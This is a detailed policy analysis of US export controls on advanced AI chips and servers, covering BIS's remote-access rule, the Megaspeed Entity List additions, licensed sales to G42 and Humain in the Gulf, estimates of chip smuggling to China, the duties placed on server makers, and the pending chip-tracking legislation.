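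An exception covers chips that only run commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show a user. This could help ByteDance, whose video apps depend on recommendations, but the system must do nothing else and must not generate new content. An operator can meter how much computing ByteDance uses, but because the same chip can both run recommender systems and generate content, the operator would need to know much more about the jobs to be sure the exception applies.

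Separately, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. The exemption does not cover the rule on Chinese tenants, so an American cloud company in Malaysia may still need a licence to serve a Chinese customer.

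It is uncertain whether BIS has the legal authority for all of this. WilmerHale questions whether the existing statute covers everything in the new rule. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it power over cloud services, so it apparently thought it needed a change in the law. The bill will lapse in January 2027 if the current Congress does not pass it.

The rule is probably easier to defend in court when it restricts new shipments, because export controls have long depended on how the buyer intends to use the goods. It is harder to defend when BIS requires foreign operators to get permission for services that use servers they already own. But many operators may comply without waiting for a court ruling, since they will need more Nvidia chips. Nvidia's suspension of shipments to the region shows how quickly suppliers can respond. BIS is accepting comments until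 19 January 2027 and could still change the rule.

### Seven companies and the missing footnote

On 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the U.S. Entity List. It cited a "significant risk" of their "being or becoming involved" in diverting advanced computing goods to unauthorised users or uses, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026).

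| Company | Country in BIS's rule | Known connection |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed International Pte. Ltd. | Singapore | Main company; also called 7Road International |
| Swiftdata Pte. Ltd. | Singapore | Megaspeed's owner, according to Fakti.bg |
| Apex Enterprise Solutions | Singapore | Alibaba subsidiary that lent money to Speedmatrix |
| Speedmatrix Sdn Bhd | Malaysia | Megaspeed subsidiary |
| PT Megaspeed International | Malaysia | Megaspeed subsidiary |
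| MSFusion Sdn. Bhd. | Malaysia | Linked to Megaspeed, according to a Commerce official |
| Megaspeed (Thailand) Co., Ltd. | Thailand | Also called 7Road International |

BIS set a presumption of denial for all seven companies, avoiding the mistake it made with Inspur in 2023, when it listed the parent company but not the subsidiary that bought the chips.

McGuire nevertheless wrote that the listing had "ZERO effect", according to Head Topics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026). He objected that the listing lacked the "footnote 4" designation, which BIS had given to Inspur and which applies a version of the foreign direct product rule. He argued that without it, the listing would not cover Nvidia's processors, because TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan.

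His conclusion does not follow for advanced chips. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* points out that a separate version of the foreign direct product rule already makes these chips subject to US export rules wherever they are made. The listing therefore does apply to them. The new controls on Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand already required a licence for most of these sales, but the listing means BIS will normally refuse one to Megaspeed.

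McGuire's argument is stronger for less advanced equipment. Some weaker AI chips, networking chips and other hardware made abroad may fall outside US rules, so Megaspeed may still be able to buy them without a licence. Tom's Hardware reports that it is unclear whether BIS left this gap deliberately. The gap would do little to help Aivres when it ships from California, because goods leaving the United States are subject to US rules even if their parts came from elsewhere. A Taiwanese or Malaysian manufacturer could benefit more if its servers did not contain advanced chips.

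The listing also does not remove the servers Megaspeed already has. It makes American spare parts harder to obtain, but the machines can keep running for some time. The remote access rule may be more important. If Megaspeed rents more than the threshold to Chinese companies, it will need a licence by 17 February, and BIS would presumably refuse one to a company it had just blacklisted.

Malaysia could have a more immediate effect. Its trade ministry said it would advise all data-centre operators in the country against providing infrastructure, space or services to the seven companies, according to Tom's Hardware. Megaspeed cannot use even the servers it owns without a building, electricity and a network connection. This would only be advice, however, and operators with existing contracts may be reluctant to lose a large tenant.

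### RiCloud AI, a Chinese-owned company in California

Neither November measure would necessarily affect a Chinese-owned cloud company that buys and runs its servers in the United States. RiCloud AI, based in San Jose, belongs to Yuxing InfoTech, a Shenzhen-based company listed in Hong Kong. CBS News found that RiCloud became an Nvidia partner within ten weeks of incorporating in 2025 and later gained "preferred" status. The US government has not accused RiCloud or Yuxing of wrongdoing.

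RiCloud agreed in 2026 to lease 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips to Agencia Comercial Spirits, a small Taiwanese whisky importer moving into data centres. The deal was worth $120 million, although Agencia had earned only $609,000 in 2025. The two sides were connected through Yuxing's chairman, Li Qiang, who had also become chairman of Agencia.

A whisky company is an unusual customer for 2,400 advanced chips, and a server maker would have good reason to ask who was going to use them. But that is not evidence of diversion, and the shared chairman may explain how the two companies came to do business. CBS News also reports that Yuxing's chief executive has a degree from a Chinese military university, but that is weak evidence of who uses RiCloud's servers.

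The law treats servers very differently depending on where they are. A supplier would need a licence to send them to RiCloud in Malaysia or Taiwan, because RiCloud's ultimate parent is in China. Like Nvidia's sales to Aivres, a delivery in California is not an export, even if the eventual tenant is abroad. Megaspeed bought its servers for use outside the United States, so BIS could restrict the shipments. To control what a tenant in Taiwan or China does with a server in California, BIS would probably need the power over cloud services that the Remote Access Security Act would give it.

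## The Gulf: licensed sales to state-backed AI companies

Server makers have no doubt that the main buyers in the Gulf are buying for national AI programmes, whereas they could not easily tell whether OBON was doing so for Thailand. The Gulf buyers' governments negotiated the sales with Washington. G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, and Humain, which Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund set up in May 2025, are state-backed and lead their countries' AI programmes. It is much harder to find out who will use the two companies' computers, or even which companies build them.

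### 35,000 chips each

On 19 November 2025, six months after President Trump visited the Gulf, the United States authorised exports to both companies. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allows each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell GB300s. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), a think-tank memo, interprets this as 35,000 chips. The limit could be twice as many, because Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a module that joins two Blackwell GPUs to an ordinary processor.

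On the lower reading, each approval would cover enough chips to fill about 490 racks of 72, worth $1.5 billion to $2.4 billion at the prices Aivres charged in South-East Asia. Aolani's order for Malaysia was almost exactly the same size. It apparently needed no licence at the time, because the requirement covered Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) but not Malaysia.

The approvals depend on G42 and Humain meeting "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the Commerce Department did not describe. The department said that BIS was "engaging with the companies" about the requirements, so some details may still have been undecided when it announced the approvals. Outsiders cannot tell whether the two companies must admit inspectors, report their customers or keep Chinese companies off their machines. BIS promised to monitor compliance, but the department did not say what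 server makers had to do.

### The UAE without licences

In July 2026 BIS went much further for the UAE. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) lets exporters send advanced chips to G42 and its cloud business, Core42, without a licence. The same applies to UAE government agencies and eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the change covers servers as well as chips. BIS set no limit on quantity, so the ceiling of 35,000 probably matters little to G42 for now.

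G42 and Core42 have this status for only 270 days, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*. It expires on 6 April 2027 unless they become "U.S. companies" or win approval to keep it. BIS did not explain what becoming a US company would involve, and incorporating in the US would not necessarily change who owns G42 or runs its data centres. The commerce secretary has 30 days to decide on an application, in consultation with the secretary of state and the national security adviser. The Pentagon, which has a vote on additions to the Entity List, has no formal role in these decisions.

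The approved government agencies include the UAE's defence ministry and armed forces, although most US chip controls aim to keep the technology from foreign militaries. In approving them, BIS cited the UAE's help against Iran, including during the American and Israeli strikes that began in February 2026. The approval does not cover state-owned companies or government contractors, so G42 needed its own entry.

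BIS also said it intended to "favorably review" applications to export chips and servers involving MGX, a state-backed Emirati investment firm. According to ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), which carries a CNBC report, MGX had invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using a digital currency from World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with the Trump family. Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the decision and called on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about possible national security risks. The payment clearly looks like a conflict of interest, but it does not show that MGX's choice of currency influenced BIS.

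Saudi Arabia got no such exemption in July, so Humain's suppliers still need licences. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the November 2026 rule on remote access restored the formal licence requirement for the country groups that include Saudi Arabia. But the rule kept the exception for approved buyers in the UAE.

### What has arrived, and who built it

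Humain received its first shipment of Nvidia chips shortly before the start of 2026, according to its chief executive, Tareq Amin. He announced the shipment on LinkedIn but did not give its size, the business magazine Amwal reported in *هُومَان تتسلم أول شحنة*. Humain was then planning to deploy up to 600,000 Nvidia units over three years, partly in the United States, where it would need no export licence. The November approval covers about 6% of that number, or 12% if each GB300 counts as two chips.

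In October 2026 Humain announced plans for a further 84 megawatts of computing with about 27,000 GPUs, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). It expected the first systems, HGX B300s, from the fourth quarter, but it is unclear how much had arrived by December. The planned power is about 3 kilowatts per GPU, enough for the servers and their cooling, so the plan at least passes the test that OBON allegedly failed.

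G42 seems to have waited longer. The Russian trade site ServerNews reported in *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (2026) that in January 2026 G42's management expected the first advanced chips within months, and that it also expected chips from AMD and Cerebras. The first chips were for the first 200 megawatts of the Stargate data-centre campus in the UAE, a project with OpenAI. At Humain's 3 kilowatts per GPU, 200 megawatts could run about 64,000 GPUs, so G42 may have needed more than its first approval allowed. It is unclear how many of the chips have arrived.

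It is also unclear which server makers supply either company. Someone has to build Humain's new machines, because Nvidia sells the HGX B300 as an eight-GPU board for installation in a server. The 27,000 GPUs would fill about 3,400 servers.

American cloud companies may also place some of the orders themselves. Amazon plans to install and manage up to 150,000 Nvidia GPUs in Riyadh under its partnership with Humain. A Taiwanese contract manufacturer might build these servers for Amazon alone, and would have little reason to know who in Riyadh was using them.

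The best-known agreement between a server maker and a Saudi buyer is Supermicro's 2025 agreement with DataVolt. DataVolt is a Riyadh-based company that develops and runs data centres and belongs to the Vision Invest group, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia bets on exporting computing, AI to the world* (2026). It is unclear what became of the agreement or whether Supermicro has delivered any servers.

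One possible reason for delay is that DataVolt's buildings may not be ready to hold many servers. *Neom partners with DataVolt on $5bn hyperscale datacentre project for digital infrastructure*, in Computer Weekly, describes the company's agreement with Neom, the Saudi state's huge development on the Red Sea, for a $5 billion data-centre site with 1.5 gigawatts of power. At the server prices in the Supermicro case, filling a site that size would cost more than $25 billion, so the $5 billion can hardly include the servers. *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM* (Martin, 2026) reports that DataVolt was still trying to speed up development of a $1 billion data centre in September 2026.

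If Supermicro supplies DataVolt, it will need to know about DataVolt's customers as well as DataVolt itself. DataVolt's chief executive, Rajit Nanda, expects Saudi Arabia to become one of the world's largest exporters of computing power within eight to ten years, Arab News reported. Exporting computing power means renting machines to customers abroad, whom Supermicro may never deal with.

### Who has to check the site and the users

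The duty to check falls first on the exporter. If Dell shipped a server to Core42, the exporter would be Dell, not Nvidia. If Microsoft sent servers to its own data centre in the UAE, Microsoft would be both the exporter and the end user.

Exporters using the July exemption for the UAE must confirm that the ultimate consignee (the final recipient) and all end users are on the approved list. They must also keep records and continue to check for sanctions, restricted parties and forbidden uses, according to Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026). A reseller between the server maker and G42 does not need to be on the list. The server maker could therefore be relying on what a reseller tells it again, although asking G42 about an order would be much easier than investigating an unknown company in Malaysia.

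It is less clear whom "all end users" covers. BIS generally uses the term for whoever receives and uses the goods, so it may not include a company that rents computing from G42 without receiving a server. If so, an exporter could confirm that G42 was approved and still know nothing about G42's customers.

The remote access rule partly closes this gap. The approval of G42 does not override BIS's controls on particular uses and users, which include the new rule. The limit on renting to Chinese companies therefore applies to G42 too, and a server maker must ask about G42's customers before it ships. It must also warn G42 that a later change of use may need authorisation, as the National Law Review notes.

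An American operator makes enforcement easier, because BIS can punish it directly. G42 knows its customers just as well but is harder for US investigators to reach. BIS can pressure G42 mainly by threatening to stop further supplies, which works as long as G42 wants newer chips. Server makers have a smaller role in enforcement here than in a sale through unknown resellers. They can confirm what they delivered and where, but they cannot monitor the tenants.

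BIS used to vet data-centre operators through a "validated end user" scheme. To qualify, a company had to meet standards for physical, cyber and personnel security and have a credible approach to human rights, and neither it nor its parent companies could have ties to military end users, according to CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces US trade regulations. BIS abolished the scheme in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight. To join the UAE list, a company now goes through a case-by-case review of US interests, its ability to comply and its record. BIS put G42 and Core42 on the list from the start without publishing an assessment of either.

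### G42's break with China

G42 used to work with Chinese technology companies, and American officials worried that those companies would benefit from anything G42 bought. G42 reportedly agreed with the US government to end its dealings with China in return for access to American technology. ServerNews links the agreement to Microsoft's investment in G42, which was $1.5 billion in 2024 according to Varma's *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports*. Suspicion of G42 continued after the agreement. Cerebras, an American chip company, had to satisfy US regulators about its financial ties to G42 and postponed its stock-market listing.

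A promise to drop Chinese suppliers is easier to check than a promise to avoid Chinese users, because an inspector walking through a data centre can spot Huawei equipment but not a Chinese tenant. BIS did not explain in July how it had verified the break or whether it had examined G42's customers.

G42's links to the Emirati defence establishment matter less for its access to chips now that the armed forces can get chips directly. Those links could still matter if G42 or the military shared computing or technology with China. The UAE is a formal US defence partner, but that status does not determine how a company there might deal with a Chinese customer.

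The UAE's ambassador in Washington presented the November approval as a sign of confidence between the two governments and pointed to Emirati investment in American data centres, energy and chip manufacturing (Al Otaiba, 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*). The UAE has also committed to matching its own AI projects with investment in American ones, according to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE*. These investments give Washington an economic reason to allow the sales, but they do not guard against misuse. BIS's export control officer in the UAE, who works with local authorities to watch for smuggling, is more useful for that.

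Supporters of the sales also argue that Gulf governments would buy from China if America refused them. Huawei has tried to sell its AI chips to the UAE, which is some evidence for this, but it does not show that Huawei could supply tens of thousands of chips as good as Nvidia's. Chinese companies have worked hard to rent Nvidia's chips abroad, and Chinese universities pay high prices for a handful of them, which suggests that Huawei cannot yet satisfy demand at home. The argument seems to me stronger over the long run, because a country that Washington refused for years would have good reason to help pay for a Chinese alternative.

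Servers sold to the Gulf also face a risk of Iranian attack, which has little to do with China. Iranian drones damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in 2026 and affected another in Bahrain, ServerNews reported, and Iran threatened to destroy the Stargate campus. Servers could be at the location listed in their export papers, with only approved users, and still be within range of an enemy of the United States.

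## Rules that make server makers check their buyers

The US government negotiated the Gulf sales with the buyers' governments. But most AI servers go to companies it has never dealt with, so it relies on sellers to find out who those companies are. Since 2025, BIS has legally required more of these checks, and in December 2026 Congress was close to also requiring a way to track exported chips. Server makers are an obvious choice to do much of this work, although regulators have written few of the rules specifically for them.

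### What a server maker's records can do

A rack of 72 restricted Blackwell chips recently turned up in a Shanghai data centre. Gigabyte, which built the rack, used the serial numbers to trace it to a customer in Malaysia, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). The customer had received it as a sample in late 2025, although Aivres charged $3 million to $5 million for similar racks. Gigabyte says it had the required export permits and a signed agreement barring resale to restricted destinations. It has asked the customer for an explanation and says it will stop supplying the company if Gigabyte confirms a breach. Financing documents link the rack to a site associated with Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive, but it is unclear who moved it to China.

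Nvidia could probably have traced the chips as far as Gigabyte, but Gigabyte knew who had bought the rack. Malaysia's government needs this kind of information too. It admits it has no specific law against re-exporting the hardware, and its trade minister has urged Nvidia to name its Malaysian buyers and share its records of customer checks.

The trace came about a year after delivery, but a server maker has earlier chances to check. Its engineers often help install large liquid-cooled racks, so they can see the building and the power supply. After installation, the maker could ask for proof of a machine's location before repairing it or updating its firmware (the software built into the hardware).

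These visits help only if the visitors are looking for diversion. Epoch AI quotes a press account of a broker whose $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company was large enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia staff. The staff wanted to make sure the equipment was properly installed and working. Epoch includes the order in its list of alleged smuggling.

Epoch also points out that smuggling is easier to detect than to intercept, because catching a repeat offender once can expose earlier shipments. If investigators find one smuggled server, they can use its maker's sales records to learn what else the same customer bought, including machines that nobody has found yet.

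Only a dozen or so companies build most AI servers, so BIS could also give them detailed instructions and check whether they complied, which it could not do with every reseller in Kuala Lumpur.

Tang and Tran discuss conditions on exports to overseas data centres, such as screened users, approved sites and auditable compliance. Their experts called these conditions "quite doable". Many of them would fall on server makers, which are often the exporters, though Tang and Tran do not single them out.

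Some former officials think sellers have asked too few questions. Daniel Remler, who used to head AI policy at the State Department, said he never got "a straight answer" about how South-East Asia could absorb so many chips without serving Chinese customers, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*. A single server maker could reasonably answer that question for its own largest customers there, though not for the whole region.

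### How many chips smugglers have taken to China

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the median, smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's total computing power. The estimate excludes computing that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch combined two estimates, one starting from chips leaving the legitimate trade and the other from chips on sale inside China. Epoch used Monte Carlo simulation for both, repeatedly drawing random values for each uncertain quantity and looking at the spread of the results.

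For the diversion estimate, Epoch listed the cases in indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which totaled about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced the total because some allegations may be wrong and some chips may never have reached China. It then scaled the result up for undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators and journalists had probably detected about a quarter of the trade, a figure influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. The resulting median was about 530,000.

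The estimate depends heavily on the detection rate. A median of 530,000 and a detection rate of 25% imply that the known cases came to very roughly 130,000 H100-equivalents after the reductions. The same cases would imply a total of 1.3 million if investigators had detected 10% of the trade, or about 160,000 if they had detected 80%. Epoch considers both rates possible.

Nearly 90% of Epoch's total also comes from two cases, the alleged Supermicro scheme (about 141,000 H100-equivalents) and Megaspeed (about 111,000). No court has found that either diversion happened on that scale. The Megaspeed figure is based on the gap between the graphics processors the company imported, at least 136,000, and the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia catalogued at Megaspeed's sites. The missing processors might be in storage or at a site Nvidia did not visit, so Epoch includes the possibility that Megaspeed diverted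 nothing.

Epoch based its resale estimate on a method from Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It multiplied the number of Chinese vendors by the number of chips each might sell. For 2024 it assumed between 38 and 150 vendors, most selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It allowed for bigger vendors from April to July 2025, when the US government also restricted the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for China. It then added an amount for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The median estimate was about 700,000, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

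The two medians are close, which is somewhat reassuring, but the estimates are not fully independent because several cases appear in both. The outside comparisons overlap too. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, reached a median of 452,000 H100-equivalents by extending the CNAS estimate that Epoch also used. The real uncertainty is therefore probably wider than Epoch's range. It still seems more likely than not that smugglers have moved hundreds of thousands of chips. Engadget, citing Bloomberg, reports that US officials believe the number exceeds 115,000.

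### What $2.5 billion of servers would mean

The alleged OBON purchases give an idea of how much can pass through one customer of one server maker. At $220,000 for an eight-chip H100 server, the price in the Lui indictment, they would come to:

$2.5 billion ÷ $220,000 ≈ 11,400 servers

11,400 servers × 8 chips ≈ 91,000 chips

This assumes that OBON bought only H100 servers. It allegedly also bought B200 servers, which cost more, so the true number of chips was probably lower. Epoch AI assumes that half the chips were B200s and estimates a total of about 80,000 chips. Its figure in H100-equivalents is higher because each B200 is about as powerful as two and a half H100s.

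| Assumption | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| All $2.5 billion, H100 servers only | 91,000 | 91,000 |
| All $2.5 billion, half B200s | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Only $510 million, H100 servers only | 18,500 | 18,500 |
| Only $510 million, half B200s | 16,000 | 29,000 |

The bottom rows count only the diversion that prosecutors have put a figure on, though prosecutors allege more without giving an amount. Epoch quotes their claim that "most of the servers" Company-1 ordered at the defendants' direction went to China, and therefore estimates that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion was diverted.

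Assuming Epoch's mix of chips, this customer would account for between 4% and 21% of all the computing power smuggled to China through 2025. The comparison is slightly circular, because Epoch used the Supermicro case to build its total. But if the allegations are even half right, Supermicro would have kept more chips out of China by firmly refusing this customer than dozens of prosecutions of small resellers would have.

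### What sellers have to do

BIS could have limited OBON's purchases without relying on anyone at Supermicro to get suspicious. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have capped most countries at about 50,000 H100-equivalents each, according to CSIS, and 91,000 H100s is almost double that. Buyers could have exceeded the cap only by meeting strict security standards to gain approved status. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100-equivalents would have needed no licence.

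Even this rule left gaps. Small buyers would have reported how much of their allowance they had used, and CSIS asked whether exporters had to do more than collect those reports. A buyer that had reached its limit could have ordered through another company. BIS never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has kept its January 2025 rule for foundries, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, but that rule does not require server makers to verify buyers.

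BIS published guidance on warning signs of diversion in May 2025, when it abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule. One sign was a data centre that could not show it had the power, cooling or space to run the servers it was buying. Officials later said something very similar about OBON. The guidance created no new licence requirement or penalty of its own. But if an exporter ignores a warning sign, BIS can more easily argue that the exporter knew, or should have known, where the goods were going.

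The H200 rule of January 2026 requires much more of a seller, but only for sales to China. Besides the limits on resale and remote use, the applicant must certify that the sales will not delay American orders or use up foundry capacity that American customers need, according to the Federal Register.

These promises are hard to check. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a study by the think tank Institute for Progress, notes that BIS gave no method for deciding whether a sale would deprive American customers. To decide this, BIS would need private information about prices and waiting times. The study estimates that the rule could allow between 787,000 and one million H200s into China. BIS's measure of processing power treats an H200 as equal to an H100, so the licensed trade could have exceeded Epoch's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025. Actual sales appear to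 have been much smaller. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that Nvidia made $2.4 billion from less-advanced chips in China in the three months to October 2026. If all of these were H200s sold at the reported price of $27,000, Nvidia sold about 89,000 of them. Nvidia has now stopped selling licensed H200s.

BIS broadened server makers' duties in its remote access rule of November 2026. They must now keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its own customers. A seller can no longer safely accept a data centre's refusal to explain, though lawyers differ on what follows from one. The National Law Review describes a refusal as a warning sign that the seller must resolve before shipping. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says BIS will presume that the seller knew of a prohibited use.

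If the same rule's licence requirement for parts of South-East Asia had applied in 2024, Supermicro would have had to describe Company-1 to BIS before shipping. The monthly reports on exempt sales to American-owned users must list the parties and their ultimate parents, any other end users, the destination, the product and the quantity. BIS will therefore get regular data on probably the least risky sales, and will have to learn about the others from licence applications.

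| Measure | What the seller must do | When it applies | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule | Get a licence or meet an exception | Top chips sent almost anywhere | Never enforced; withdrawn |
| May 2025 guidance | Look into warning signs | Doubts about a buyer or site | Advice, not a separate rule |
| H200 rule | Certify US supply and controls on users | Licence applications for China | In force; Nvidia has stopped sales |
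| Remote access rule | Keep records of the data centre's customer checks | Advanced chips or servers for foreign data centres | In force; open to comment |
| Chip Security Act | Provide location or inventory tracking | Advanced AI chips sent abroad | Attached to defence bill; not law |

Breaking the binding rules carries the ordinary penalties for export violations. A wilful violation is punishable by up to 20 years in prison. BIS doesn't have to prove wilfulness to impose a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction. It can also bar a company from exporting, which a server maker that sells worldwide would probably fear more than a fine.

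### The bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. It would also require chip manufacturers to share credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which summarises a House committee's announcement. The announcement does not mention a similar duty for server makers. It would be surprising if the final rules left this out, since the server maker may well hear about a diverted machine first.

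In early December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, along with the AI Overwatch Act and a bill on chipmaking equipment. The chip measures are likely to become law because, as Eastland notes, Congress has passed this package every year for half a century. They have also survived the negotiations to reconcile the House and Senate versions, when the White House typically lobbies for final changes. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, persuaded Congress to remove a different chip bill from the package.

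The AI Overwatch Act mainly governs what companies may sell. It would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. An earlier version, which a House committee approved 42 to 2 in January, would also have let Congress stop individual licences, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, opposed that version because he thought it would limit the president's freedom to act. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the White House has since contributed provisions on Chinese access to overseas data centres.

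Under a fourth bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, whistleblowers whose information led to a successful case could receive 10% to 30% of the fines, and employers could not punish staff for lawful reports. The Senate passed the bill in May 2026 and sent it to the House, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. A compliance officer whose evidence led to a $100 million fine could receive at least $10 million, which might well outweigh the risk of crossing a powerful colleague.

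### How location checks work

One common way to locate a chip is to time its responses. A computer at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a request, and the chip signs its response with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur gets a response within 5 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip must be within 500 kilometres. It cannot be in Shanghai, because a round trip from there would take at least 38 milliseconds.

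A smuggler could not make the chip look closer than it is, because nobody can make a signal travel faster. Delaying the answer would only make the chip look further away. The method depends on keeping the key inside the chip, because a smuggler who copied the key could answer from Malaysia on behalf of a chip in China.

Real networks take indirect routes, which makes the results less precise. Experts consulted by Tang and Tran described the early prototypes as "coarse but useful", with errors of a few hundred miles. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a CSET estimate that the error is about 20 miles at best. Even the cruder figure would usually be enough to tell Malaysia from China, since Kuala Lumpur is over a thousand miles from the Chinese mainland. A 20-mile error could confuse Hong Kong with Shenzhen, but US export rules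 treat both as China.

Chips that do not respond are harder to assess because they may be in China, in storage, awaiting repair or on a secure network with no outside connection. Tang and Tran's experts therefore saw location data mainly as a way to decide which chips to investigate. If a thousand chips stop responding a week after delivery, for example, an inspector can start with those.

The server maker's records would also be most useful here. A signal from Malaysia means little unless someone knows where that chip is supposed to be. Nvidia can link the signal to a chip, and the server maker can link the chip to a server, an order and a delivery address.

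### Nvidia's checks on its customers

Nvidia first asked server makers to help check buyers in 2024. At the Commerce Department's request, it asked Supermicro and Dell to spot-check customers in South-East Asia, according to Asia Financial's *Nvidia Looking Into How Its Chips Ended Up In China*, which carries a Reuters report on The Information's findings.

Five people involved in smuggling told The Information that they had evaded Supermicro's inspections. Some customers had copied serial numbers from genuine servers onto others, and some smugglers had changed the numbers that the operating system displayed. Inspectors therefore cannot rely on the serial number on either the label or the screen.

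By December 2024, a person close to Supermicro had described the copied serial numbers to The Information. The audit for which the OBON conspirators allegedly prepared a warehouse of dummies came about eight months later, in August 2025. If others at Supermicro knew about the earlier cases, they had good reason not to rely on labels in that audit.

Nvidia tightened its server checks again in 2026, as Chen reported in July, but it is unclear what changed. In November it began requiring cloud companies in South-East Asia to join a monitoring programme if they wanted official partner status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November it extended the idea to all "neoclouds" (specialist AI cloud companies) outside the United States. They will have to install Fleet Intelligence, free Nvidia software that can report a chip's identity and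 location during BIS inspections.

Nvidia also plans to inspect sites after delivery and to appoint a chief compliance officer, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia has not announced a start date for the software requirement or a penalty for ignoring it. Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 data-centre chips so far, fewer than Megaspeed alone imported.

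The announcement weakens one argument against the Chip Security Act. An industry group that includes Nvidia had said that tracking chips was untested and might be technically impossible, but Nvidia now presents its own tracking software as part of the answer to smuggling. The change also affects resellers such as International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that set up its Asian hub in Malaysia this year (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

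### The objections

Insiders can defeat a company's checks, as prosecutors say Liaw and Chang did at Supermicro. More paperwork would not have helped much, because the two men allegedly helped produce the false documents. Sending information to people whom a sales executive cannot overrule would help more. A licence application goes to BIS, and an outside auditor can report to the independent directors. Whistleblower rewards would give junior staff a way to bypass their bosses. A determined founder could still lie, but he would have to deceive more people.

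Buyers may also move to a less careful server maker. This is a serious problem for voluntary checks, since the careful firm loses the sale and the servers may go to China anyway. Legal duties that apply to every maker reduce the problem, but some may still check less thoroughly than others. Nvidia could do more, because every maker of Nvidia servers needs its boards. It could withhold them from makers that fail to check their buyers, and tell the others when one of them has refused a suspicious customer. But Nvidia profits from the sales it would be policing.

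Nvidia and data-centre operators, which some critics would make responsible instead, are better placed to do some checks but cannot fully replace server makers. Nvidia writes the software that locates its chips, and it managed to catalogue Megaspeed's servers, but it may not know where a server maker delivered a particular board. A data-centre operator knows who is renting its servers, but a dishonest one has a strong reason to hide its customers. Government can reasonably ask all three for what they know and compare the answers. A gap like the 50,000 processors apparently missing at Megaspeed can be found only by comparing what a company bought with what it has.

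The cost to honest sellers depends on how well officials target the duty. Suppose a proper site visit costs $50,000. An order of 94 eight-chip H100 servers, roughly the size at which the remote access rule begins to apply, is worth about $21 million, so the visit would add about a quarter of 1% to the price. On an order for one server, it would add more than 20%. It makes sense to require visits for large orders and simpler checks for small ones, provided that sellers add together orders from related buyers. Delay may cost more than the visit, because AI servers lose value quickly and a new cloud company may have loans to repay.

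Finally, Nvidia and others argue that controls help Huawei. Tang and Tran give this some support, since they think intrusive conditions make Beijing more worried about spying and more determined to use Chinese chips. But they also cite reports that Beijing already requires some companies to buy domestic chips as a condition of importing foreign ones, which helps Huawei whatever Washington does. Chinese factories also cannot yet make enough chips to replace those that controls keep out. The Institute for Progress estimates that a million H200s would provide about four times as much computing power as all the AI chips China could make in 2026.

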